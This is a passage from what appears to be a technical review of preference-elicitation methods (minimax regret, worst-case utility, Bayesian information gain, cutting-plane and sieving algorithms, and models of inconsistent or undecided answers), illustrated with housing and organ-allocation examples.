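Working out the effect of every possible question can take too long while a person is waiting. Boutilier and colleagues developed a shortcut called the current solution strategy, in which the system considers only the policy it would recommend now and the rival that produces that policy's maximum regret. In the housing example these are A and B. Their experiments used questions that tighten the upper or lower bound on one part of the utility function, and compared the shortcut with a strategy called "halve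 largest gap", which reduces uncertainty evenly across the function. Halving the largest gap had the better theoretical guarantee, but the current solution strategy worked much better in practice because it skipped questions that were irrelevant to the decision. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) proposes a more general version, in which the system examines the parts of the utility function that determine the scores of those two options and asks about the one that could reduce regret most.

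### Worst-case utility

A more cautious criterion ignores rivals and looks only at how badly a policy could score. The system recommends the policy that achieves

max over *x* of min over *w* in *W* of *w*·*x*.

In the housing example, maximizing worst-case utility selects C, which scores at least 0.607 for any weights in the triangle. Minimax regret selects A from the same information. The official who cares only about total benefit would get 0.72 from C but could get 0.90 from another option. Unlike worst-case utility, minimax regret counts this 0.18 shortfall.

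Vayanos and colleagues use this criterion to choose questions as well as recommendations. If *W*(*q*, *s*) is the set of weights left after answer *s* to question *q*, the best single question achieves

max over *q* of min over *s* of max over *x* of min over *w* in *W*(*q*, *s*) of *w*·*x*.

The system chooses a question assuming that the person will give the least helpful answer and that, after it recommends a policy, the true weights will turn out to be the least favourable of those still possible. If the questions must all be fixed in advance, as on a paper form, the program has to prepare a recommendation for every pattern of answers, which means 1,024 recommendations for ten questions. When later questions can depend on earlier answers, the researchers' method chooses each question as if it were the last.

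One of their theorems shows that, under this criterion, asking questions cannot improve the guarantee if the available policies form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two policies is also available. In the housing example, suppose the city could apply policy B in 46 per cent of cases and C in 54 per cent, and the scores blended in the same proportions. This mixture would score at least 0.619 for every set of weights in the triangle, before any questions were asked. No question can guarantee more, because even the best policy scores only 0.619 at one set of weights, about (0.41, 0.30, 0.30), and the official's answers might always be consistent with those weights.

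The theorem matters for allocation because officials can adjust many policies gradually, for example by changing the size of a quota or the points awarded for waiting time. The more nearly such policies can be blended, the less useful it is for a system based on worst-case utility to ask questions. The proof does not carry over to regret, which Vayanos and colleagues chose for their housing study because it usually gives less conservative recommendations.

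### Expected information gain

The methods so far treat all the weights in *W* alike. A Bayesian method gives each set of weights a probability, p(*w*), and updates it after each answer *s* by Bayes' rule:

p(*w* | *s*) = P(*s* | *w*) p(*w*) / P(*s*).

An unlikely answer makes some weights less probable without ruling them out, so one mistake does less damage. The usual way to choose a question is by its expected information gain. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, write it in two equivalent forms, which in the notation used here are

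EIG(*q*) = E[KL(p(*w* | *s*) ‖ p(*w*))] = H(*s*) − E[H(*s* | *w*)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the answer moves the probabilities, and the expectation averages over the possible answers. In the second form, H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the person's weights.

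The subtracted term keeps the system from asking questions whose answers would reveal nothing about the person's weights. Suppose two policies tie for every plausible set of weights and the person will choose between them at random. Each answer is equally likely, so H(*s*) is one bit. Knowing the weights would not make the answer more predictable, so the subtracted term is also one bit and the question scores zero. For a person who never makes mistakes, the subtracted term is zero, and the best question is the one whose two answers are closest to equally likely.

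Fukuda and Inoue study the combined preferences of a population, but the formula applies equally to one person. They also multiply the information gain by the probability that the respondent will answer, which the program estimates from earlier questions with the same number of options. A choice among eight options gives more information than a choice between two, but more people may skip it.

A Bayesian system can choose questions to improve its recommendation rather than to learn the weights. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) replaces maximum regret with expected regret, the average loss from recommending one option when another is available. At each step, the person compares the current recommendation with its best challenger. If every set of weights in the housing triangle is equally likely, the recommendation is A and the challenger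 is C, because C beats A over a much larger area than B does. The current solution strategy paired A with B, which can beat A by more but is less likely to beat it.

Three policies allow only three comparisons, and each of the criteria can score them. The table gives the maximum regret and the lowest score that the system could guarantee after the less helpful answer. The information gain again assumes that all weights in the triangle are equally likely and that the official makes no mistakes.

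| Question | Maximum regret afterwards | Lowest score afterwards | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.033 | 0.607 | 0.87 |
| A or C? | 0.027 | 0.607 | 1.00 |
| B or C? | 0.064 | 0.619 | 0.40 |

Comparing A with C is best for both regret and information. Comparing B with C is best for worst-case utility but is the least informative of the three questions. The current solution strategy compares A with B, which is not the best in any column but comes close on regret.

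Zilberstein and colleagues object that the performance of Bayesian methods depends on the starting probabilities and the assumed pattern of mistakes. The methods can also be slow to compute, and they give probabilities rather than a firm limit on the error. How much the lack of a firm limit matters depends on how far one trusts the assumptions behind such limits, including that *W* contains the true weights.

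### Cutting first, then sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted both the speed of cutting planes and a limit on the number of questions. Their algorithm begins with a fixed number of cutting-plane questions, 30 in the heart transplant study. If the weights are still not precise enough, it starts a second phase, called sieving.

Sieving finds the weights by searching for the person's favourite outcome profile. The algorithm considers hypothetical profiles in which the squares of the attribute values add up to 1, and rescales the weights so that their squares also add up to 1. The profile with the highest weighted score then has attribute values equal to the weights, so finding the person's favourite profile reveals the weights. The algorithm covers the space of profiles with a fine grid, which contains millions of points for six attributes and an error of 0.05, and then eliminates points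 in rounds.

In each round, the algorithm draws a small random sample of the surviving profiles and asks enough comparisons to rank them. The ranking can also rule out profiles that have not been compared. If a person prefers *x*₁ to *x*₂ and *x*₂ to *x*₃, and their utility is linear, then starting at *x*₁ and moving in the direction from *x*₁ to *x*₂, or from *x*₂ to *x*₃, must lower their utility. Any surviving profile that the algorithm can reach from the sample's winner by such moves therefore cannot be the favourite. On average, this eliminates at least half the survivors in each round. The algorithm can also use the cuts from the first phase to drop any profile that is worse than the current favourite for all the weights in *W*. When few profiles remain, it finds the best by direct comparison.

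The expected number of questions is at most

*O*(*d*² log²(1/*ε*) log(*d* log(1/*ε*))) + *T*,

where *d* is the number of attributes, *ε* is the permitted error and *T* is the number of questions in the first phase. The *O* means that the expression leaves out a constant multiplier. With a multiplier of one, six attributes and an error of 0.05, the formula gives more than 900 questions. The bound therefore guarantees that the procedure will finish but is of little use for planning a survey.

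The simulations were more encouraging. The researchers used six attributes, as in the heart study. For each level of accuracy, they drew 20 random sets of weights and tested every method on them, allowing at most 250 questions. Random questions never reached the required accuracy within that limit. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions at the stricter levels, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The two-phase algorithm needed fewer than sieving, cutting planes or minimax regret. It roughly matched attribute-wise binary search, a recent algorithm by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik that comes close to the theoretical minimum.

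A difference between the two-phase algorithm and attribute-wise binary search appeared when the simulated people made mistakes. Before each comparison, the simulation added a random error of up to *δ* in either direction to the score of one profile. The two-phase algorithm then had 30 per cent less error. It was still far from accurate in the noisiest tests (*δ* = 0.1), for which the researchers report only that its error stayed below 0.35. An error of 0.35 is an angle of about 20 degrees between the estimated and true weights, compared with 3 degrees for the target of 0.05. Mistakes are particularly harmful in the sieving phase because an inference that combines many answers also combines their errors.

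Minimax regret is slower at learning weights, but it was not designed for that task. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields (2004), in *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-Price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, designed it to find a good allocation in an auction. Zilberstein and colleagues adapted it to learn weights by measuring regret over all the hypothetical profiles, where the maximum regret of an estimate is exactly half the square of its largest possible error. To reach an error of 0.05, the method must therefore reduce regret to 0.00125, a loss so small that few people choosing among real policies would care about it.

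### Learning the weights or making a recommendation

Suppose the housing official prefers A to C. A is then the best of the three policies for every set of weights still possible, so its maximum regret is zero and the system can stop. Very little is known about the weights at this point, since the weight on total benefit could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1. A cutting-plane method would continue with more questions, but none of them could change the recommendation.

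But if analysts then design a policy F that scores 0.85 on total benefit, 0.55 on equality and 0.45 on need, the guarantee fails. A's maximum regret rises from zero to 0.063 and F's is 0.05, so the system has to question the official again. With precise weights, it could have scored F immediately. Zilberstein and colleagues give this as their reason for learning weights. The policies open to a transplant system change with medical practice and the supply of donors, and their software searches for a new policy instead of choosing from a list. They also average several people's weights, which they couldn't do if they had only a good recommendation for each person.

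Learning weights precisely is also a different goal from predicting which of two options a person prefers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies how to train language models on human comparisons, but its argument applies to any linear utility. If all plausible values for the difference in utility between two options are above zero, the first option is better, and there is no need to narrow the range, even if it is wide. A much narrower range that includes zero leaves the preference open. Methods that minimise overall uncertainty tend to ask about the pair with the wide range, whereas Zhao and Jun's algorithms concentrate on the pair whose range includes zero.

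They aim to predict the preference in every pair. They note that finding a single winner requires another design, because a close contest between two poor options has no effect on which option wins. A system that must choose one housing policy from a short list should therefore ask different questions from one that must rank the whole list. Neither set of questions is ideal for designing new policies.

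### Simulated tests of recommendations

Vayanos and colleagues judged methods by the quality of the recommendation. On randomly generated data, they compared their worst-case utility method with random questions and four established methods. The polyhedral method chooses questions that shrink the set of possible weights as much as possible, much like cutting planes. The probabilistic polyhedral method and the robust method of Bertsimas and O'Hair are variants that allow for mistaken answers. The ellipsoidal method is a related Bayesian method. They tested each method on 50 simulated people, adapting the questions to their answers.

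The researchers rescaled guaranteed utility so that 0 is the guarantee before any questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the person's weights. They also recorded the true rank of the recommended option, where 1 is the person's favourite. The table gives the results after ten questions, averaged over datasets of different sizes.

| Method | Guaranteed utility, worst person | Guaranteed utility, average | True rank, average |
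|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case utility | 0.91 | 0.94 | 4.3 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4.0 |
| Random | 0.54 | 0.70 | 7.1 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5.7 |
| Polyhedral | 0.25 | 0.64 | 6.7 |
| Robust (Bertsimas and O'Hair) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 7.8 |

The worst-case utility method does much better on guaranteed utility, as expected, because that is what it tries to maximise. True rank is a fairer test, since a recommendation can be excellent before the system can prove it. On true rank, the better method depends on the number of questions. After three questions, the worst-case method's average rank was 7.2, compared with 10.9 for the ellipsoidal method. By the tenth, the ellipsoidal method was slightly ahead on average, though its worst recommendation was still poorer, with an average rank of 19 compared with 14.

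The polyhedral method's results are good evidence that learning weights and recommending well are different tasks. The method chooses questions to shrink the set of possible weights, yet its recommendations had lower guaranteed utility than those based on random questions. Its questions narrowed the weights without separating the leading candidates for the recommendation.

Choosing questions carefully also helps when they are fixed in advance. One well-chosen question guaranteed a utility of 0.62, more than the 0.56 from ten random ones, and ten well-chosen questions guaranteed 0.78. The computer took more than two hours on average to choose all ten, which would be acceptable for a printed questionnaire.

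The researchers ran similar tests with minimax regret, using smaller datasets because the calculations are harder. The recommended option's true rank averaged 1.7 over one to ten questions, compared with 1.95 for the ellipsoidal method and 2.6 for random questions. On another dataset, they compared their two criteria directly. Questions chosen for worst-case utility produced a guaranteed utility of 0.84 and a maximum regret of 0.58, while questions chosen for regret produced 0.75 and 0.53. Each criterion did better by its own measure, but the choice between them mattered much less than whether questions were chosen carefully or at random.

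### Simulated officials and real housing data

The same researchers had Los Angeles in mind for their housing study, but their data came from 16 Continuums of Care, the local networks that coordinate homelessness services in the United States. The records covered 22,165 single adults without shelter who were assessed between 2015 and 2018, and included what help each person received and whether they were still housed a year later. *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions*, a project page from the USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, describes the intended users as policymakers at the Los Angeles homeless services authority, who would compare two options and say whether they strictly prefer one or are indifferent.

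The researchers generated 25 candidate policies. Each is a small decision tree that asks up to three yes-or-no questions about a person and then gives that person's probability of receiving long-term supportive housing, short-term rental assistance or services alone. To vary the policies, they drew random weights for each one and computed the best tree for those weights, subject to the supply of housing. To estimate the results of policies nobody has tried, they needed a statistical model of who had received which kind of help and another of how they fared. The estimates are reliable in large samples if at least one of the models is right and the records contain everything that influenced both the help people received and how they fared.

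Seventeen attributes describe each policy. One measures effectiveness, two measure how simple the tree is, and the other 14 concern fairness. Ten of those 14 are average results for particular racial, age or gender groups.

With questions fixed in advance, a single question chosen for minimax regret did better than ten random questions on average. When the system could adapt, it always found the simulated official's favourite policy after seven questions if the official made no mistakes. When the official did make mistakes, the recommended policy was always among their top six. Small errors in the assumed size of the mistakes moved the worst-case rank by only about half a place on average in the adaptive version.

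Seven answers cannot come close to determining 17 weights, so the system recommended well without learning them. Seven is also close to the minimum. If each of 25 policies is some official's favourite, it takes at least five answers of the form "A is better" or "B is better" to always identify an official's favourite, because four answers have only 16 possible patterns.

The design made the task easier in some respects, because linear weights both generated the policies and represented the simulated officials' preferences, so the menu contained policies suited to the kind of person choosing. The random weights used to generate the policies are also not much like a real official's. Drawing 17 weights evenly gives each attribute one seventeenth of the total on average, so the 14 fairness attributes together received about 82 per cent and the total number of people housed about 6 per cent. These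 shares exaggerate the difference, because housing more people also raises the group averages. Still, how much each value counted depended largely on how many attributes the analysts happened to define for it.

### Simulated and real decision-makers

A simulated official has fixed weights from the start and applies them the same way to every question. If real people construct their preferences as they answer, as Slovic concluded, an adaptive system's early questions could influence the weights it later reports. Drawing weights at random also ignores any pattern in what real officials want. If most of them have similar priorities, a Bayesian method that started from realistic probabilities might need fewer questions than in the simulations.

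The ranking of the methods could change too. Cutting-plane questions compare profiles that score equally under the current best estimate, so the choices become very close as the estimate improves. An error-free simulated person answers these questions as reliably as any others, but a real person is likely to find them the hardest, particularly when each profile has six or more attributes, and may be tired by the fortieth. A method with slightly more but easier questions could do better with people even if it did worse in every simulation. Fukuda and Inoue's allowance for skipped questions is a step towards modelling this burden, but it depends only on the number of options, not on how difficult the choice is. Trials with real participants are needed to measure the rest of the burden.

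The guarantees also depend on correct answers. Suppose the official's true weights are 0.7 for total benefit, 0.2 for equality and 0.1 for need. A is then the best policy, with a score of 0.73. If the official misreads the first question and says B is better than A, a system that treats every answer as certain discards the true weights and recommends C, reporting a maximum regret of 0.027. C scores 0.674 under the true weights, so the actual loss is 0.056, about twice the reported maximum.

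## Theory of inference from inconsistent and forced answers

Suppose the housing official says that policy A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Each answer requires a difference in score to be positive:

*w*·(A − B) > 0, *w*·(B − C) > 0, *w*·(C − A) > 0.

The three left-hand sides add up to zero, because each policy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Three positive numbers can't add up to zero, so no weights fit. No other formula that gives each policy a single score fits either, since A would have to score higher than itself. A system that treats every answer as certain therefore has no weights left and can't make a recommendation.

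To continue, it needs some account of how the answers arose. The official may have made a mistake when comparing policies that are almost equally good. The official may also have had no settled view and picked one because the question required an answer, or may care about something that the scores leave out.

### Random error

The Bradley–Terry model, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used to learn scores from answers, attributes contradictions to chance. A fuller version of its formula adds a number *β* for how reliably the person follows their own weights:

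P(*x* over *y*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*w*·*x* − *w*·*y*))).

When *β* is zero, the person answers at random, and when it is very high, the person almost never errs. Suppose *β* is 10 and the official's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which give A a score of 0.62, B 0.61 and C 0.64. The official chooses A over B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.52, B over C with probability 0.43, and C over A with probability 0.55. Multiplying the three gives a 12 per cent chance of the cycle.

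If the official cared only about total benefit, they would choose A over B with a probability of 98 per cent, and the cycle would have a probability of 1.4 per cent. Observing the cycle therefore multiplies the odds of the first set of weights over the second by about nine. A Bayesian system can learn from a contradiction because people contradict themselves more often when the options are close in value to them.

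The Bradley–Terry model fits occasional slips better than habits. Under the model, a cycle and its reverse are equally probable whatever the weights, because multiplying the choice probabilities gives the same numerator and denominator in both directions. An official whose answers formed the same cycle in the same direction every week would be following a pattern that the model can't represent.

### A limit on total error

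Vayanos and colleagues limit the total size of the errors instead of assigning them probabilities. Each answer *k* comes with an error *ε*ₖ of zero or more, and the answer "*x* is better than *y*" requires only that

*w*·(*x* − *y*) > −*ε*ₖ, where *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … ≤ Γ.

If the person is indifferent, the two scores may differ by at most *ε*ₖ. The system keeps every set of weights that makes all the answers acceptable under some division of the budget Γ among them.

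For a cycle of three, the budget must cover the gap between the best and worst policies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the only wrong answer is that B beats C, which uses 0.03 of the budget. The smallest gap for any weights that respect the official's ranking is about 0.023, so no weights fit a smaller budget. A budget of 0.05 keeps the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but excludes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the gap is 0.07. Policy C is then the best, or within 0.003 of the best, for all the weights that remain. The contradictory answers still produce a clear recommendation, but the choice matters little because, under any of these weights, even the worst policy is within 0.05 of the best.

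Vayanos and colleagues suggest setting the budget by assuming that each option's utility has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*. For *K* questions and a desired confidence *p*, they propose

Γ = 2*σ*√*K* erf⁻¹(2*p* − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which statisticians use to calculate normal probabilities. Ten questions, a *σ* of 0.02 and 95 per cent confidence give a budget of about 0.15. The formula is only a guide, because it lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, while the budget adds up their sizes.

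Bertsimas and O'Hair limit the number of wrong answers instead, so an answer can be wrong by any amount. Vayanos and colleagues consider this too cautious, because it allows for mistakes even when one option is far better. But people do misread questions. The official in the earlier example did so and chose B, although the official's true weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 put A ahead by 0.16. A budget of 0.05 would discard those weights, but allowing one wrong answer would keep them. Bradley–Terry with a *β* of 10 would also keep them, because it gives this mistake a 17 per cent chance.

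### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these repairs assume something about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not work out the reward function from that alone.

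For any behaviour, some planner produces it whatever the person wants, which proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. An official who always picks B over A may want what B offers and choose well, want what A offers and reliably choose the wrong policy, or want nothing and pick B out of habit. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of *β* and of every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts who require *β* to be positive are assuming that people tend to choose what they want, and no number of answers could confirm that assumption.

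Caution alone doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, if every reward function remains possible, any course of action has a worst-case regret of at least half the greatest regret possible.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that this favours absurd explanations. In one, the person wants nothing and their planner just lists the observed behaviour. In another, the person's only desire is to do exactly what they do. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation must generate. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, also adds only a few symbols, so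 simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture and is less convincing. If wants and biases really do produce people's behaviour, a detailed account of them could be the shortest program that generates it. However, this objection does not resolve the problem of reversed preferences.

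### Extra assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions about one another all the time. In elicitation, it helps a great deal to assume that more of each value is better and that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Together, these two modest assumptions exclude the reversed official and the official who wants nothing, but they don't exclude systematic biases, such as a tendency to pick whichever policy is listed first.

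Information about how a person reached a decision can also help in inferring their values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and bets against Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want to win money and think she will because of her cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and think he will because he seems confident. Different reasoning leads her to the same bet. An official's written explanation may provide similar evidence if it describes the reasoning that actually produced the choice, but stated reasons sometimes conflict with choices.

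Researchers can also study people's mistakes in tasks where the goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a program on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, so that the program learns to infer goals from behaviour without an explicit model of human error. A housing agency could ask officials to apply weights printed on a card, record their mistakes, and use these to interpret the choices they make by their own values. The method works only if people behave the same way in both tasks, and an official who applies printed weights accurately may still be torn when the weights are their own. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function.

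More observations help only under further assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies their rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes a known rule connecting rewards to choices, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann leave that rule open. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much observers' conclusions depend on the rule. Observers who know only that someone's choices become as good as the best available over time can identify the person's favourite action in each situation, but can say nothing general about how the person ranks the others. If they can also assume a particular pattern of random error, they can estimate the whole reward function and bound how wrong the estimate is.

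Some biases cannot be detected from behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model someone who repeatedly tries several options and learns from the results, but sometimes misperceives them. If this person recognises 90 per cent of successes and mistakes 20 per cent of failures for successes, an option that works half the time will seem to work 55 per cent of the time. The person will then behave exactly like someone who accurately observes an option with a 55 per cent success rate. Confirmation bias, however, depends on what the person already believes, and Biechy and colleagues prove that an experimenter can detect it by making a favoured option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased person will abandon the option and a strongly biased one will not. Deceiving housing officials in this way would be hard to justify, but an analyst could correct a suspected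 false belief and ask the question again.

When several reward functions may fit the evidence, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the action with the best worst-case result across them. Minimax regret uses the same logic. Both methods first need assumptions that rule out absurd reward functions, because if the official might want the opposite of what they choose, every recommendation has a terrible worst case.

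### Indecision

A person who has no settled answer may be torn between two good options, unimpressed by both, or unable to see a difference that matters. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked online survey participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could choose to flip a coin, while another of 60 had to pick a patient. Each person answered 15 questions.

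The group that had to choose a patient picked the more popular one 83 per cent of the time. In the group that could choose a coin flip instead, 581 answers favoured the more popular patient, 74 favoured the other, and 275 were coin flips. Discarding the coin flips gives the more popular patient a share of 89 per cent, and splitting them equally gives 77 per cent, so neither method matches the forced answers. If the two groups had similar views, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. The study's statistical test probably overstates the certainty of the difference, because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent.

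People who are undecided therefore don't always value the options equally. When two otherwise identical patients had three and four drinks a week, participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. Most of those who were allowed to flip a coin instead did so. A system given only the forced answers might infer that a difference of one drink a week mattered a great deal to participants.

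McElfresh and colleagues then compared five models of indecision. In each, the three possible answers have scores *S*₁ and *S*₂ for the two patients and *S*₀ for "undecided", and the person gives answer *r* with probability

exp(*S*ᵣ)/(exp(*S*₀) + exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂)).

In the table, *u* is a linear utility and *λ* is a threshold that varies from person to person. *S*₂ is *S*₁ with the patients swapped.

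| Model | When people are undecided | *S*₁ | *S*₀ | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | The patients are close in utility | *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) | *λ* | 29 people |
| Max-δ | The patients are far apart in utility | *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) | Twice the gap, minus *λ* | 11 people |
| Min-U | Neither patient has high utility | *u*(*x*) | *λ* | 8 people |
| Max-U | Both patients have high utility | *u*(*x*) | Twice the lower utility, minus *λ* | 22 people |
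| Dom | Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | Smallest lead on any feature | *λ* | Nobody |

Under Min-δ with a *λ* of 0.5, someone who sees a gap of 0.2 between the patients is undecided 45 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a gap of 2.

The final column covers the 106 participants in a second survey who chose the coin at least once. Each person made 40 comparisons, and the researchers fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. A neural network was the best fit for 30 people, a standard model similar to Bradley–Terry for five, and random guessing for one. No single explanation suits everyone, and near ties explain only some of the indecision. The failure of Dom is weak evidence against conflict as a cause, because the model requires a lead on every feature, a very demanding standard.

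### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a less demanding account of conflict. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities, each of which ranks whole decision rules. When the person compares two options, the model counts the evidence for each option separately instead of immediately subtracting one from the other. If the two amounts add up to less than a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is above the threshold but the two amounts are nearly equal, the person is in conflict.

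The same calculation applies to the three housing policies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A's lead over B on total benefit is worth 0.20, and B's leads on equality and need are together worth 0.19. A's lead over C on total benefit is worth 0.09, and C's leads on equality and need are together worth 0.11. Suppose the official needs total evidence of at least 0.25 to care about a comparison, and a difference of at least a quarter of that total to decide it. The official is then in conflict over A and B but indifferent between A and C. A weighted sum treats both comparisons as near ties, with gaps of 0.01 and 0.02.

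Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case of theirs, in which both thresholds are zero and each case can be judged on every priority without reference to any other case. They then relax these two conditions one at a time.

### Priorities about the whole rule

Some priorities make sense only across many cases. Suppose a city official has two flats to allocate to two households, *a* and *b*, and *a* is in greater need. The official gives equality a weight of 0.9 and need a weight of 0.1. This adapts an example by Flanigan and Si, in which the weaker priority is to favour one's own relatives.

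| Who gets the first and second flat | Equality | Need | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *a* | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| *b* and *a* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| *b* and *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system asks who should get the first flat. Equality favours *a* by one point if the second flat goes to *b*, and *b* by one point if it goes to *a*. The question doesn't mention the second flat, and if the official treats both possibilities alike, these effects cancel out. The official then chooses *a* because of need, and does the same when asked about the second flat. The system concludes that the official cares only about need and recommends giving both flats to *a*, which scores 0.10, although another allocation scores 0.95. Repeating the questions would not help, because the answers contain no information about the weight the official puts on equality.

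A priority of this kind can also mislead the system. Suppose the official wants *a* to receive 60 per cent of the flats and *b* 40 per cent, and scores each allocation as minus the sum of the squared differences from those shares. One flat each scores −0.02, two for *a* scores −0.32, and two for *b* scores −0.72. If *b* gets the second flat, giving the first to *a* improves the score by 0.70. If *a* gets the second flat, giving the first to *b* improves it by 0.30. An official who averages the two cases will lean towards *a* for both flats. A system that judges each flat separately will then recommend giving both to *a*, although the official prefers one each.

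Flanigan and Si show that equal treatment, the principle that a rule should treat similar people alike, can disappear in the same way. They also note that priorities about the whole rule can produce cyclic answers. An official who gives such answers may therefore have a coherent aim that the model omits, and treating the cycle as random error would hide that aim.

The complete loss of a priority depends on the assumption that people give equal consideration to everything that might happen in the other cases, but an official who has just given the first flat to *a* may remember this and give the second to *b*. The problem also comes from asking about single cases, not from pairwise comparison itself. If the official had compared "both flats to *a*" with "one flat each", the first answer would have revealed the concern for equality. This is a strong argument for comparing whole policies by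 their results, as Vayanos and colleagues do.

### The cost of forcing an answer

Flanigan and Si used simulations to study what happens when undecided people have to choose. A simulated person chose among five candidates for a resource, each with five features. The researchers drew 40 random sets of true weights and estimated each set from pairwise comparisons, using a Bayesian method that assumed the Bradley–Terry model. When undecided, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer, or chose the candidate most like themselves. Regret in the table is a percentage of the difference in utility between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case column compares the largest possible loss on one decision with the largest difference in utility between the best and worst candidates.

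| How undecided people choose | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the weights were between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important priority, the system gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs, so they appeared more single-minded than they were. Coin tosses added noise without favouring any priority. The typical recommendation was still good in all three cases, but the system could make serious errors on unusual candidates. The way Flanigan and Si drew the true weights may have made the average results look better, since most simulated people put most of their weight on one or two features.

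The simulated people were then allowed to say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the method's total error in the weights, out of a possible 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. With forced answers, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these people followed Bradley–Terry perfectly. When the system discarded undecided answers, the error was 0.34. Discarding them is especially harmful because the remaining questions are no longer a fair sample of the trade-offs.

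Undecided answers are useful because they limit the weights from both sides. A choice of A over B shows only that the evidence for A is stronger, whereas conflict shows that the evidence on each side is strong and nearly equal. Asking people whether they were in conflict or indifferent barely changed the speed of learning, so a single "undecided" button would be enough for estimating weights. Forced answers did better only when the thresholds were so high that the simulated people were undecided about most questions.

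These gains assume that people report indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may report indecision to avoid a difficult choice, which would make their answers less informative. Others may never report it. In McElfresh and colleagues' second survey, 26 of the 132 people who had a coin available never used it. The gains might also be smaller with a fixed questionnaire, because each question in the simulations was chosen to be as informative as possible.

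### The case for linear models

Much of this evidence is compatible with using simple weighted sums. All five of McElfresh and colleagues' models use linear utilities and differ only in how they explain indecision. Modelling indecision improved prediction modestly. For the typical participant who could flip a coin, the best indecision model assigned an average probability of about 0.44 to the answers held back for testing, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. The neural network could represent much more complex preferences, but its average was 0.32, slightly worse than guessing among three answers. It had fitted the 20 training answers almost perfectly, including their noise. With so few answers from each person, a simple model can predict better than a more realistic one.

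People can also check a linear model. An official can read that equality has a weight of 0.3, see how much total benefit the system would give up for it, and object. This review is valuable because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the answers alone can't show whether a weight reflects a preference or a bias. The official's judgement is also imperfect, because people's assessments of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions.

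The appeal to prediction is the weakest part of the defence. In the example of the two flats, a model with all its weight on need would predict every answer correctly and still recommend one of the worst rules. The linear model in the heart transplant study predicted about three-quarters of answers, which is useful evidence, but only about the kind of question the researchers asked. Average regret can also be low when the recommendation is badly wrong for an unusual patient.

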